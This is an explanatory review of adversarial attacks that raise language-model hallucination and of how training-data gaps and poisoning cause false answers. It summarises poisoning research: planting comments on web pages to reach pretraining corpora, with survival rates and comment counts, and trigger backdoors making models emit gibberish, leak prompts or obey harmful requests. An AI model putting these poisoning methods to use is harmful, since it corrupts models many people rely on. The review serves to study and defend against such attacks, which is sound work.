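# Adversarial attacks that raise hallucination rates in language models, and the role of training-data quality

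## What counts as a hallucination, an attack and good training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing. Chatbots, coding assistants and search tools use these models, which sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, although the word does not have its medical meaning here of a perception with no outside cause.

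Most hallucinations are unintended, but people can also provoke them. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input or training data that is meant to make it hallucinate. An attacker may reword a question, build a false claim into it, plant a false document where the model will fetch it, or publish false text that ends up in training data. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are related attacks, but they can succeed without the model stating anything false. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or file that diverts a model from its user's task.

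### Factual errors and unfaithful answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In their opening example, they asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three tries, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, so all three answers are factual errors, meaning statements that contradict the facts of the world.

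An unfaithful answer contradicts the text supplied with the question or has no support in it. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary stating that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article reported that the agency approved it in 2019. A reader can catch this mistake from the article alone. Papers often use the term "intrinsic hallucination" for this failure, and "extrinsic" for a conflict with the training data or the outside world.

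In the vaccine example, the summary is wrong on both counts. When the supplied text is itself false, however, a summary can be faithful to it and still be factually wrong. If an attacker alters the article to report a rejection, a model that summarises it accurately will repeat the false claim. A test of faithfulness would record no error, even though the attack worked.

Kalai and colleagues note that a common alternative definition treats hallucination as output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their proofs cover both definitions because they assume the training data contains no false statements. Data poisoning, the deliberate placing of text in training data to change what the trained model does, breaks that assumption. If a model repeats a planted falsehood, its output is grounded in the training data, so the alternative definition would not count it as a hallucination.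 For studying attacks, it is therefore safer to use the wider definition, which counts any fluent statement that is false or unsupported as a hallucination, wherever the model got it from.

### Counting abstentions separately

An abstention is a response such as "I don't know" or a refusal to answer. It is neither correct nor a hallucination, so a fair test counts all three separately. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

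Current scores show how much this matters. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures both factual recall and how well models recognize gaps in their knowledge. Their company, Artificial Analysis, tests models independently and revised the question set in October 2026. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has the highest net score, 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and ignores abstentions, so about 12% of the answers must be wrong and about 9% must be abstentions or partial answers.

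The same page also lists a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.2, that is roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%. The term usually means the share of all answers on a stated set of questions that contain a hallucination, which gives 12% for the same wrong answers.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest figure on Artificial Analysis' measure, 4%, so at most 4% of all its answers are wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But its net score is not among the top three, so it answers about two-thirds of the questions or fewer correctly. It makes fewer errors partly because it answers fewer questions. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, and its name suggests 1.7 billion parameters, very few for a current model. A model can do well on this measure even if it can answer few questions correctly, provided it declines those it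 would get wrong.

Developers face the same trade-off between successive versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net accuracy is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error.

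If an attack experiment doesn't count abstentions, it can completely miss the attack's effect on hallucinations. When accuracy falls from 80% to 60% under attack, the lost 20 points may be falsehoods, refusals or a mixture, and only the falsehoods are hallucinations. An attack may also turn an abstention into a false answer, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The software company Vectara, which ranks models by how faithfully they summarise articles, addresses a similar problem by publishing an answer rate next to its error rate. It computes the error rate only on articles that a model summarises, so a model could otherwise rank higher by refusing the difficult ones.

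### How a model is built, and where an attacker can act

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Anthropic describes the corpus for its 5.1 models as a mix of publicly available internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic's web crawler collects pages from public sites and skips anything behind a password or sign-in. The company then removes duplicates and filters the text with classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists similar sources, along with material from partner organisations, users, human trainers and researchers. Some developers later train a finished model further on new text to update or specialise it, which is called continual pretraining.

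Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses a smaller set of examples to shape how the model responds. Once deployed, the model answers a user's prompt from its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step first fetches documents for the question, and the model answers from those.

Outsiders' text can enter at every one of these stages, though the access an attacker needs differs a good deal.

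| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, continual pretraining | Text in the corpus | Ability to publish text online |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples | A way to supply examples, or the model weights |
| Prompt | Wording, premises, planted details | Answers only |
| Fetched documents | A page or file the model will use | Ability to publish text online, or to add files to the collection |

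An attacker can publish text online without interacting with the model. A crawler may not collect the page, and the filters may not keep it, but if the text gets into the training data, it may affect everyone who uses the model. An attacker who can see only the model's answers has the same access as an ordinary customer, who can try a prompt, read the result and try another.

Output probabilities are the numbers a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. An attacker who can see them can tell how close a wrong answer came to appearing, even when an attempt fails. Access to the weights helps an attacker most, because they can then calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the output, or fine-tune the model and distribute the altered copy. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and attack prompts that work on it sometimes work on closed models too.

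Cossio places adversarial attacks among the prompt-related causes of hallucination. This is too narrow, since three of the four rows in the table lie outside the user's own prompt. Prompt attacks also have the least obvious victim, because whoever types a misleading question usually reads the answer too. Experiments with such questions therefore mainly measure how fragile a model is. They describe a practical danger when somebody else controls part of the prompt, as with a pasted email or a shared template.

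### What good training data means

Training-data quality has at least five parts, and a corpus can be strong in one and weak in another.

Coverage is whether the data contain a given fact, and in how many documents. One measure is the singleton rate, the share of facts of one kind that appear exactly once. Coverage also stops at a model's knowledge cutoff, which Anthropic gives as June 2026 for its 5.1 models.

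Correctness is the share of statements that are true. Researchers can estimate it by checking a sample against a trusted reference. Kalai and colleagues note that any large corpus contains errors and half-truths, but they also show that a model trained on flawless data would still make mistakes.

Repetition, the number of copies or near-copies of the same passage, is easy to confuse with coverage. A thousand copies of one web page state a fact a thousand times, but they are still one source, and any error in the page appears in every copy. Deduplication improves this aspect of data quality but does not directly correct errors.

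Conflict is the share of facts on which documents disagree. Documents can disagree without anyone having made an error. For example, a 2018 page saying the FDA had approved no Ebola vaccine and a 2020 page reporting an approval were both correct when written.

That leaves provenance, meaning who wrote a text, when, and how it entered the corpus. This is the hardest part for outsiders to measure in commercial models. Anthropic and OpenAI name the kinds of sources they use but don't give the share of each.

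Poisoning affects these parts unevenly. A planted falsehood lowers correctness, and it creates conflict if the corpus already contains the true version. If nobody else has written about the subject, the falsehood creates no conflict, and coverage would appear to improve if measured by counting documents. This is one reason to suspect that thinly covered subjects are easier targets, though it needs testing.

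### One try or thirty

Attack papers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the attack produced a hallucination. Many count a question if any of K tries produces a hallucination, and experiments that search for damaging rewordings of a question nearly always do. This best-of-K rate differs from a hallucination rate, though both are percentages of questions.

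Suppose a model answers a question falsely on 2% of tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through 30 tries without a falsehood is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.55. So the chance of at least one falsehood is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45.

If a model hallucinates in 2% of its answers, a tester who asks each question once will report a rate of 2%. A tester who asks 30 times and keeps the worst answer will report 45%, and one who asks 100 times will report 87%. These rates are not directly comparable, because they differ only in the number of tries and not in the model's error rate per answer.

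Readers also can't convert between the single-try and best-of-30 rates without knowing how errors are spread over the questions. The 45% assumes that every question has the same 2% risk on each try. If instead one question in fifty always fails and the rest never do, both rates are 2%. With independent tries, a single-try average of 2% is therefore compatible with a best-of-30 rate anywhere between 2% and 45%. A real attacker, who learns from failed tries, can achieve a higher rate.

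OpenAI's reports on prompt injection count successful attacks both per query and per scenario. In one test, the GPT-5.6 card divides successful attacks by total queries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of queries in the company's own test of instructions hidden in outside content, an attack success rate of 0.21%. On a separate set of 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated rate of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%. The two tests use different attacks as well as different counting methods, so the gap has more than one cause. But if the 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 8.5% would correspond to only about 0.6% per attempt.

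Hallucination experiments can correct for this by giving the unaltered question as many tries as the attacked one. If 30 plain repetitions produce at least one falsehood on 45% of questions and 30 adversarial rewordings do so on 50%, the rewording has added little.

### Error rates without an attack

The 12% for Claude Fable 5.2 is one usable baseline, but the questions are hard. Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy for current models, which lowered most models' scores.

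*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures hallucination in coding, a setting closer to everyday work, by counting how often models name software packages that do not exist. Across five models, invented packages made up between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions. Rates were lower for prompts drawn from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers (2.3% and 3.1% in two sets), than for prompts that a language model had written (4.8% and 5.4%). Claude Haiku 4.5's rate drops from 3.6% to 2.3% when measured per response instead of per package mention.

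The available numbers for live conversations are older. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, 4.5% of claims from the reasoning version of GPT-5 were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. OpenAI's 2026 system cards use a harder test of conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are far above those in ordinary use.

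A strong model in 2026 that is not under attack can therefore be expected to hallucinate at a rate of roughly a few per cent on routine tasks and about one answer in eight on difficult factual questions. This estimate cannot replace a measurement on the same questions without the attack, because changing the question set alone can double the rate, as the package results show.

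## How gaps and errors in training data produce false answers

Training data is one reason models give false answers even when nobody attacks them. A corpus can leave a fact out, mention it only once or state it wrongly. In the best-known analysis of missing and rare facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that flawless training data would not prevent mistakes in models that closely match its statistics.

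### From writing statements to judging them

The proof by Kalai and colleagues begins with what they call the Is-It-Valid problem, in which a judge decides whether a given statement is valid. This task is easier than writing. All plausible statements of one kind, such as sentences that give a named person a birthday, are divided into valid statements (V) and errors (E). Half of the test statements come from the training text, and half are random errors.

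Any language model can act as the judge, because it gives every statement a probability. The judge accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, one divided by the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Whenever the judge goes wrong, the same model will go wrong in writing:

- Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of the possible errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes.
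- Suppose the judge rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the training text on either side of the threshold, also gives a tenth of its own probability to rejected statements. Each valid statement among them can take up at most 1/|E|. If errors far outnumber valid statements, nearly all of that tenth therefore goes to errors.

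Together, the two cases give a lower bound on the share of the model's output that is wrong:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test. The term |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the calibration gap, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of the training text.

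A model with a large δ could avoid errors, but pretraining tends to reduce δ. Whenever δ is above zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all accepted statements by the same factor would improve the model's predictions of its training text.

The bound is high where valid statements are hard to tell from errors. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, whereas birthdays follow no pattern. Other errors come from a weakness in the model rather than missing data. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one.

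### The singleton rate

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to the singleton rate, which is the share of statements in the training text whose fact appears only once. Anyone with the corpus could calculate it. If the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday is stated only once, the singleton rate is 20%.

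According to a classic estimate due to Alan Turing, the chance that the next statement in further text of the same kind concerns a birthday not yet seen is roughly the share of statements seen exactly once, so here it is also about 20%. A calibrated model gives about that much probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess at them, and a guess is right one time in 365, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

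The 200 singletons indicate how much the text leaves out; they are not the predicted errors. The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If the corpus covered 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 six times each, it would contain 5,000 statements, and the singleton rate would be 4%.

The full theorem has several correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

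where N is the number of training examples. For N = 1,000 the third term is about 2.4, or 240 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing in the worked example. With the same singleton rate and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The 20% is therefore a rule of thumb for large corpora. A matching upper bound shows that it is also about as well as a calibrated model needs to do: with 100 million examples, some calibrated model has an error rate of no more than about 20%.

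These results depend on strong assumptions. The training text contains only correct answers and abstentions, and each question has one correct answer, which people always write in the same way. No answer gives a clue to any other, and the model receives each question as often as it occurs in training. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the corpus and varied wording to push real rates higher. Clues, such as a surname that hints at a birthplace, would often push them lower.

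Abstention changes the result most, because "I don't know" counts as a valid answer. A model that always gives this answer has an error rate of zero, as does a database that answers a fixed list of questions and declines the rest. The bound does not apply to either because both are badly calibrated. The proof therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, and later training can weaken the calibration it relies on. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

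Adding abstentions to the training text lowers the minimum rate of false answers but doesn't eliminate it. If 1,000 examples of "I don't know" were added to the 1,000 birthdays, the singleton rate would fall to 10%, because the model would abstain half the time. One in five of its remaining answers would still be a wrong guess.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers can teach a pretrained model to abstain, so the proof alone does not explain why deployed models still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring that favours guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, using a marking guide that may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

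Their remedy is to put the marking scheme in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs three. In general, a confidence threshold t goes with a penalty of t/(1 − t). A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

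Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a simple check. For the check, the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring this cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would drop it. When the question stated the marking scheme, the check improved the score for every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

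The experiment shows that ordinary scoring can discourage a method that reduces hallucinations. It does not show that scoring caused the models to guess, since nobody trained a model under different scoring rules. Stating the penalty was not enough to stop the guessing. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

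### Experiments that vary how often facts appear

Researchers have since tested the effect of the singleton rate by building training sets in which they control how often each fact appears. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration also rose.

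They then fine-tuned four small language models on sets of invented biographies whose singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. More singletons again meant more hallucinations. These were versions of T5 and GPT-2, models from 2019, so the experiment confirms the direction of the effect but not its size in current systems. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who developed the theory, reviewed the paper for publication.

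In the same experiment, Miao and Kearns tested whether repetition helps by repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training. In the smallest T5 model, hallucinations fell by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about those biographies, so it wrote about less familiar ones less often. But its accuracy on direct questions stayed level, whereas it would have kept improving under normal training.

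The result did not fully hold for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Late repetition increased its hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages helped neither type of model. The finding is a reason to question removing all duplicates, but it does not yet establish how to use repetition in pretraining.

Reducing the number of singletons may also reduce the number of discoveries a model makes. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In science, some unseen statements are plausible guesses. If half the guesses in a field are true, a model that makes them should produce one discovery for each hallucination.

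To test this, researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more correct proposals. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated, as the theory predicts. A developer who removes rare facts to reduce hallucinations may therefore lose some true answers that are not in the corpus.

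Limited memory can also produce falsehoods. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) reports tests in which tiny two-layer models had to distinguish a list of facts from non-facts. A model with 15,145 parameters, or one per fact, gave some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. A model may therefore fail to distinguish a fact from a plausible falsehood even when the fact is in its training data.

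### Whether false training text sets a minimum

All these results concern facts that are missing, rare or hard to store. Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat errors from their training text, but they do not analyse this mathematically. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, offer a formula for it. If η is the share of training examples that are false, d is the capacity of the model and n is the number of examples, they state that

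expected hallucination rate ≥ η × (1 − O(√(d/n))).

The O term shrinks towards zero as the data grows, so with unlimited data the minimum would be η. The paper cites an estimate that 2–3% of claims in common web scrapes are demonstrably false, which would make that the lowest rate a developer could reach with such text.

The formula comes without a derivation. A footnote explains only why it contains no confidence level, and the formula does not use the "error tolerance" introduced in the sentence before it. The formula is also wrong as a general claim, because a model that always abstains never hallucinates, whatever text it was trained on.

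Repetition can also cancel errors. Suppose 3% of statements are false, independently of one another, and the training data states each fact five times. The chance that three or more of the five statements are false is about 0.03%, so a model that adopted the majority version would be wrong roughly a hundred times less often than the formula allows.

False statements in the training text set a minimum error rate for a model that reproduces the text's mix of true and false statements. If 3% of the statements about a fact are false and the model samples its answers in the same proportions, it will be wrong about that fact 3% of the time. A model can also repeat a false statement that is the only one on its subject, because no correct statements outnumber it.

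Where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. Errors scattered over well-covered facts do little harm to a model that tends to repeat the most common version of a fact. The same number of errors, all about a subject that few documents cover, could determine the model's answers on that subject. Someone who poisons a corpus can choose where the errors go, so a model that is robust to random errors may still be vulnerable to planted ones.

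### Tracing false answers back to the corpus

Researchers can also start from a model's false answers and search the corpus for their origin. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models, split them into small claims and checked each one automatically. They then took samples of the false claims, searched for them in pretraining corpora and sorted them into three types. In type A, the corpus contained the correct fact; in type B, it contained the false claim, or a true one that the model had taken out of context; and in type C, it contained neither. The results differed sharply between tasks.

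| Task | Sample of false claims | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Naming software packages | 25–73 invented packages for each of eight models | 38% (OLMo) to 72% (Llama-3-70B) appeared in the corpus |
| Senators' education | 500 cases from six models | For Llama models, the correct institution was commonly in the corpus |
| Meetings between historical figures who could not have met | 100 for each of three models | The two names rarely appeared in the same document |
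| Summarising news articles | 100 claims from the better models | 83% misread the article, 17% added an outside fact |
| Simplifying text | 49 claims with a term that could be checked | 65% of the terms appeared in the corpus |

The summaries show the limits of any explanation based on training data. In 83% of cases, the model misread correct information in its input, which makes these answers unfaithful. The errors about senators also challenge the simplest version of the coverage argument, because those facts were probably in the models' training data. The singleton theorem is consistent with these errors because it sets only a lower bound on errors.

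The package figures need more caution. OLMo, which had the lowest rate, is the only one of the eight models with public training data. For the others, Ravichander and colleagues searched public corpora as stand-ins, using C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The samples are also small. Llama-3-70B's 72% represents 21 of 29 packages, so one package changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

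A match in the corpus also does not prove that the model learned the name there. The matches include "my_class" and "container", which are so common that they would turn up in almost any large collection of code. Ruling out coincidence would require running the same search on plausible names that the models never produced.

Ravichander and colleagues read some of the matching documents, and few of the sources they describe contain false statements. Often the "package" was a file inside one project, a function within another package, or part of a program in a different language. A corpus can therefore lead a model to produce false answers without containing a false statement, so fact-checking the text would not remove the problem.

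### How well frequency predicts false answers

If gaps in the training corpus cause hallucinations, counting how often the corpus contains a question's words should help predict them. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using two RedPajama models whose 1.3-trillion-token training corpus is public. They counted how often short sequences from each question and answer appeared in the corpus, then trained simple classifiers to separate correct answers from hallucinations. Half the answers in the test sets were hallucinated. The accuracies below are for a small decision tree classifying the larger model's answers.

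| Benchmark | Probability of the answer only | With corpus counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |

The first two gains are tiny, and the gain on TriviaQA is smaller than the variation between runs. The third looks large partly because it is measured against a weak baseline. A single cut-off on the probability of the answer reaches 64.2% on NQ-Open, which reduces the gain to 8.5 points. Results on NQ-Open also vary widely between runs.

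Some of that gain is unrelated to knowledge. The decision tree isolated a group of 57 hallucinations, and the examples that Zhang and colleagues give from it are outputs containing only "Q:", which is a formatting fault. The richer classifier also received the probability of the question, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to the counts alone.

Word counts are a crude measure of coverage. A corpus can mention the Tower of London thousands of times without including its completion date. It can also contain a fact in words that don't match the question, and 44% of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions appear nowhere in the corpus. The weak result therefore shows more about word counts than about coverage.

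Studies that count something closer to the fact itself have had different results. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested models on naming who wrote academic papers, using citation counts as a stand-in for how often each paper appears in training data. It found that hallucination rates fell as citations rose, across models and disciplines. The researchers also checked that citation counts track how often the papers' titles appear in a large text corpus.

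*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between a concept's frequency and the hallucination rate when models matched phrases in clinical notes to codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. But the study measured frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not in training data. A condition that doctors mention every day may rarely appear online with its code, so the study does not refute the link between training-data coverage and hallucination.

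### When common facts crowd out rare ones

How often a fact appears in the training data may matter less than how often competing answers appear. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this mathematically for a model choosing between two candidates. If the corpus links one candidate to the task much more often, that association can outweigh evidence in the prompt for the other. For example, a model given a description of an obscure chemist might name a famous one instead. This could also explain some of the wrong answers about senators whose correct education was in the corpus, if the models had seen a better-known institution far more often in similar sentences.

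Testing for crowding out requires varying how often competing facts appear while holding everything else constant. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that does this by further training existing models on short biographical sentences. Each person appears in 40 sentences. Two always contain a weak association, between two and 28 contain a strong one, and the rest contain neutral facts. The test prompts stay the same, so differences between the trained versions reflect the imbalance in the training sentences. The researchers measured how far the imbalance shifted a model's preference between two candidate answers. This directly tests crowding out, but a shift in preference becomes a hallucination only when it is large enough to change the answer.

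## How false text enters pretraining data, and how much is enough

Anyone who can publish online can try to crowd out a true statement with false ones. This works only if the false text gets into the training corpus and there is enough of it to change the model's answers. Most poisoning experiments test only how much false text is needed, because the researchers add it to the corpus themselves.

### From a comment box to a corpus

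Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often false text would get into a corpus if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's web pages. The attacker in their scenario does not know which pages a developer will collect and has no access to the training process. A comment reaches the corpus only if the page takes comments, the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the page then survives filtering. The overall chance is the product of the three probabilities:

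P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

In a sample of 181,857 pages from a 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. Common Crawl's web archive supplies most of the text in several open training corpora. To get the 71.9%, the researchers took saved copies of pages with comments and replaced the real comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran a standard program that strips out menus and other clutter, and counted the comments that remained.

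The filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus, kept 5.5% of the pages. Rules on length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8%. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both.

About one page in 750 therefore enters the corpus with its planted comment. The filters seem to discard most pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text, since only 7.2% of pages with their original comments survived. The filters also do not check facts, and a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter. Survival did not significantly improve when a language model revised such comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

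An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would need to post roughly 6,300 comments, since the chance of success on a page with comments is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. Across all pages the chance is only 0.13%, which would mean trying about 190,000 pages, but most of those have no comment box and the attacker can skip them.

Several practical obstacles would raise that number. Graf and colleagues separately counted 372,883 pages with comments and found that only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. Saved pages do not show whether a site has spam filters or moderators, and an attacker cannot be sure that a crawler will visit after the comment appears. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers simulated all the comments instead of posting them on live sites. They also tested only one filtering pipeline, and AI companies may filter more strictly.

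Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison exaggerates the threat. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it, and a page with one short planted comment counts the same as a whole encyclopedia article.

Advertisements failed as a route into pretraining data, even though anyone can buy space on other people's sites. Of more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. None of the slots contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames that text extraction does not reach. The little readable text came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

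In some data pipelines, a language model also rewrites web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the filters and found that rewriting removed the strangest-looking poison but kept most of the false statements written in ordinary prose. Planted claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%.

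### What remains after fine-tuning

The effects of poisoned pretraining data also have to survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and safe.

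Three of their attacks used a trigger, a phrase that switches on the poisoned behaviour. Depending on the attack, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential prompt or comply with a harmful request. The fourth needed no trigger and planted conversations that always favoured one product over a rival, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After fine-tuning, the gibberish, the leaked prompts and the planted preferences remained, but the model no longer complied with harmful requests.

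Zhang and colleagues also found that poisoning 0.001% of tokens was enough for a lasting effect, but showed this only for the gibberish attack. They tested false comparisons only at 0.1%, which is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons they planted.

They considered 0.1% realistic because of an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before one of its regular snapshots. In the corpus they used, that would have poisoned about 0.27% of the data. Wikipedia now makes up a much smaller part of some corpora, such as Dolma 3, where even an attacker who rewrote every article could not reach 0.1% of the documents.

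Graf and colleagues repeated the preference test with text that an attacker could post as comments. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text always favoured one of two rivals, for example Boeing over Airbus. For each of 20 new questions, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

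The table gives the change in this score, in percentage points, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Model size | Dose (share of tokens) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
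| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the largest model, a dose of 0.01% raised the score from 52.5% to 71.2% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the poisoned model scored 54.6% and the clean one 51.3%. Increasing the dose a hundredfold barely changed the effect that remained after fine-tuning, so the remaining two or three points may be noise. At 0.1%, the researchers also tried planted text without labels marking questions and answers, which is the hardest kind to filter out. It had no effect on the largest model after fine-tuning (−0.3 points).

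This is hard to reconcile with the lasting preferences that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams fine-tuned on different data, which may explain the discrepancy. Both planted their text as conversations between a user and an assistant, so the chat format alone cannot explain it. It will remain unclear how much of a planted preference a typical chatbot would keep until someone tests both kinds of poison with the same fine-tuning.

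Neither experiment measures a hallucination rate, because both only compare the probabilities of two prepared answers. The amounts of poisoned text were also large compared with what an attacker could deliver. For the largest model, 0.001% of tokens is about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length tested. If 4% of comments survive, an attacker would have to post about 260,000.

### Medical falsehoods in The Pile

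The clearest evidence that planted text changes what a model writes comes from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public corpus of research papers, books, code and web pages. Most of its medical text comes from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical research, but a significant part comes from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that nobody checks for accuracy.

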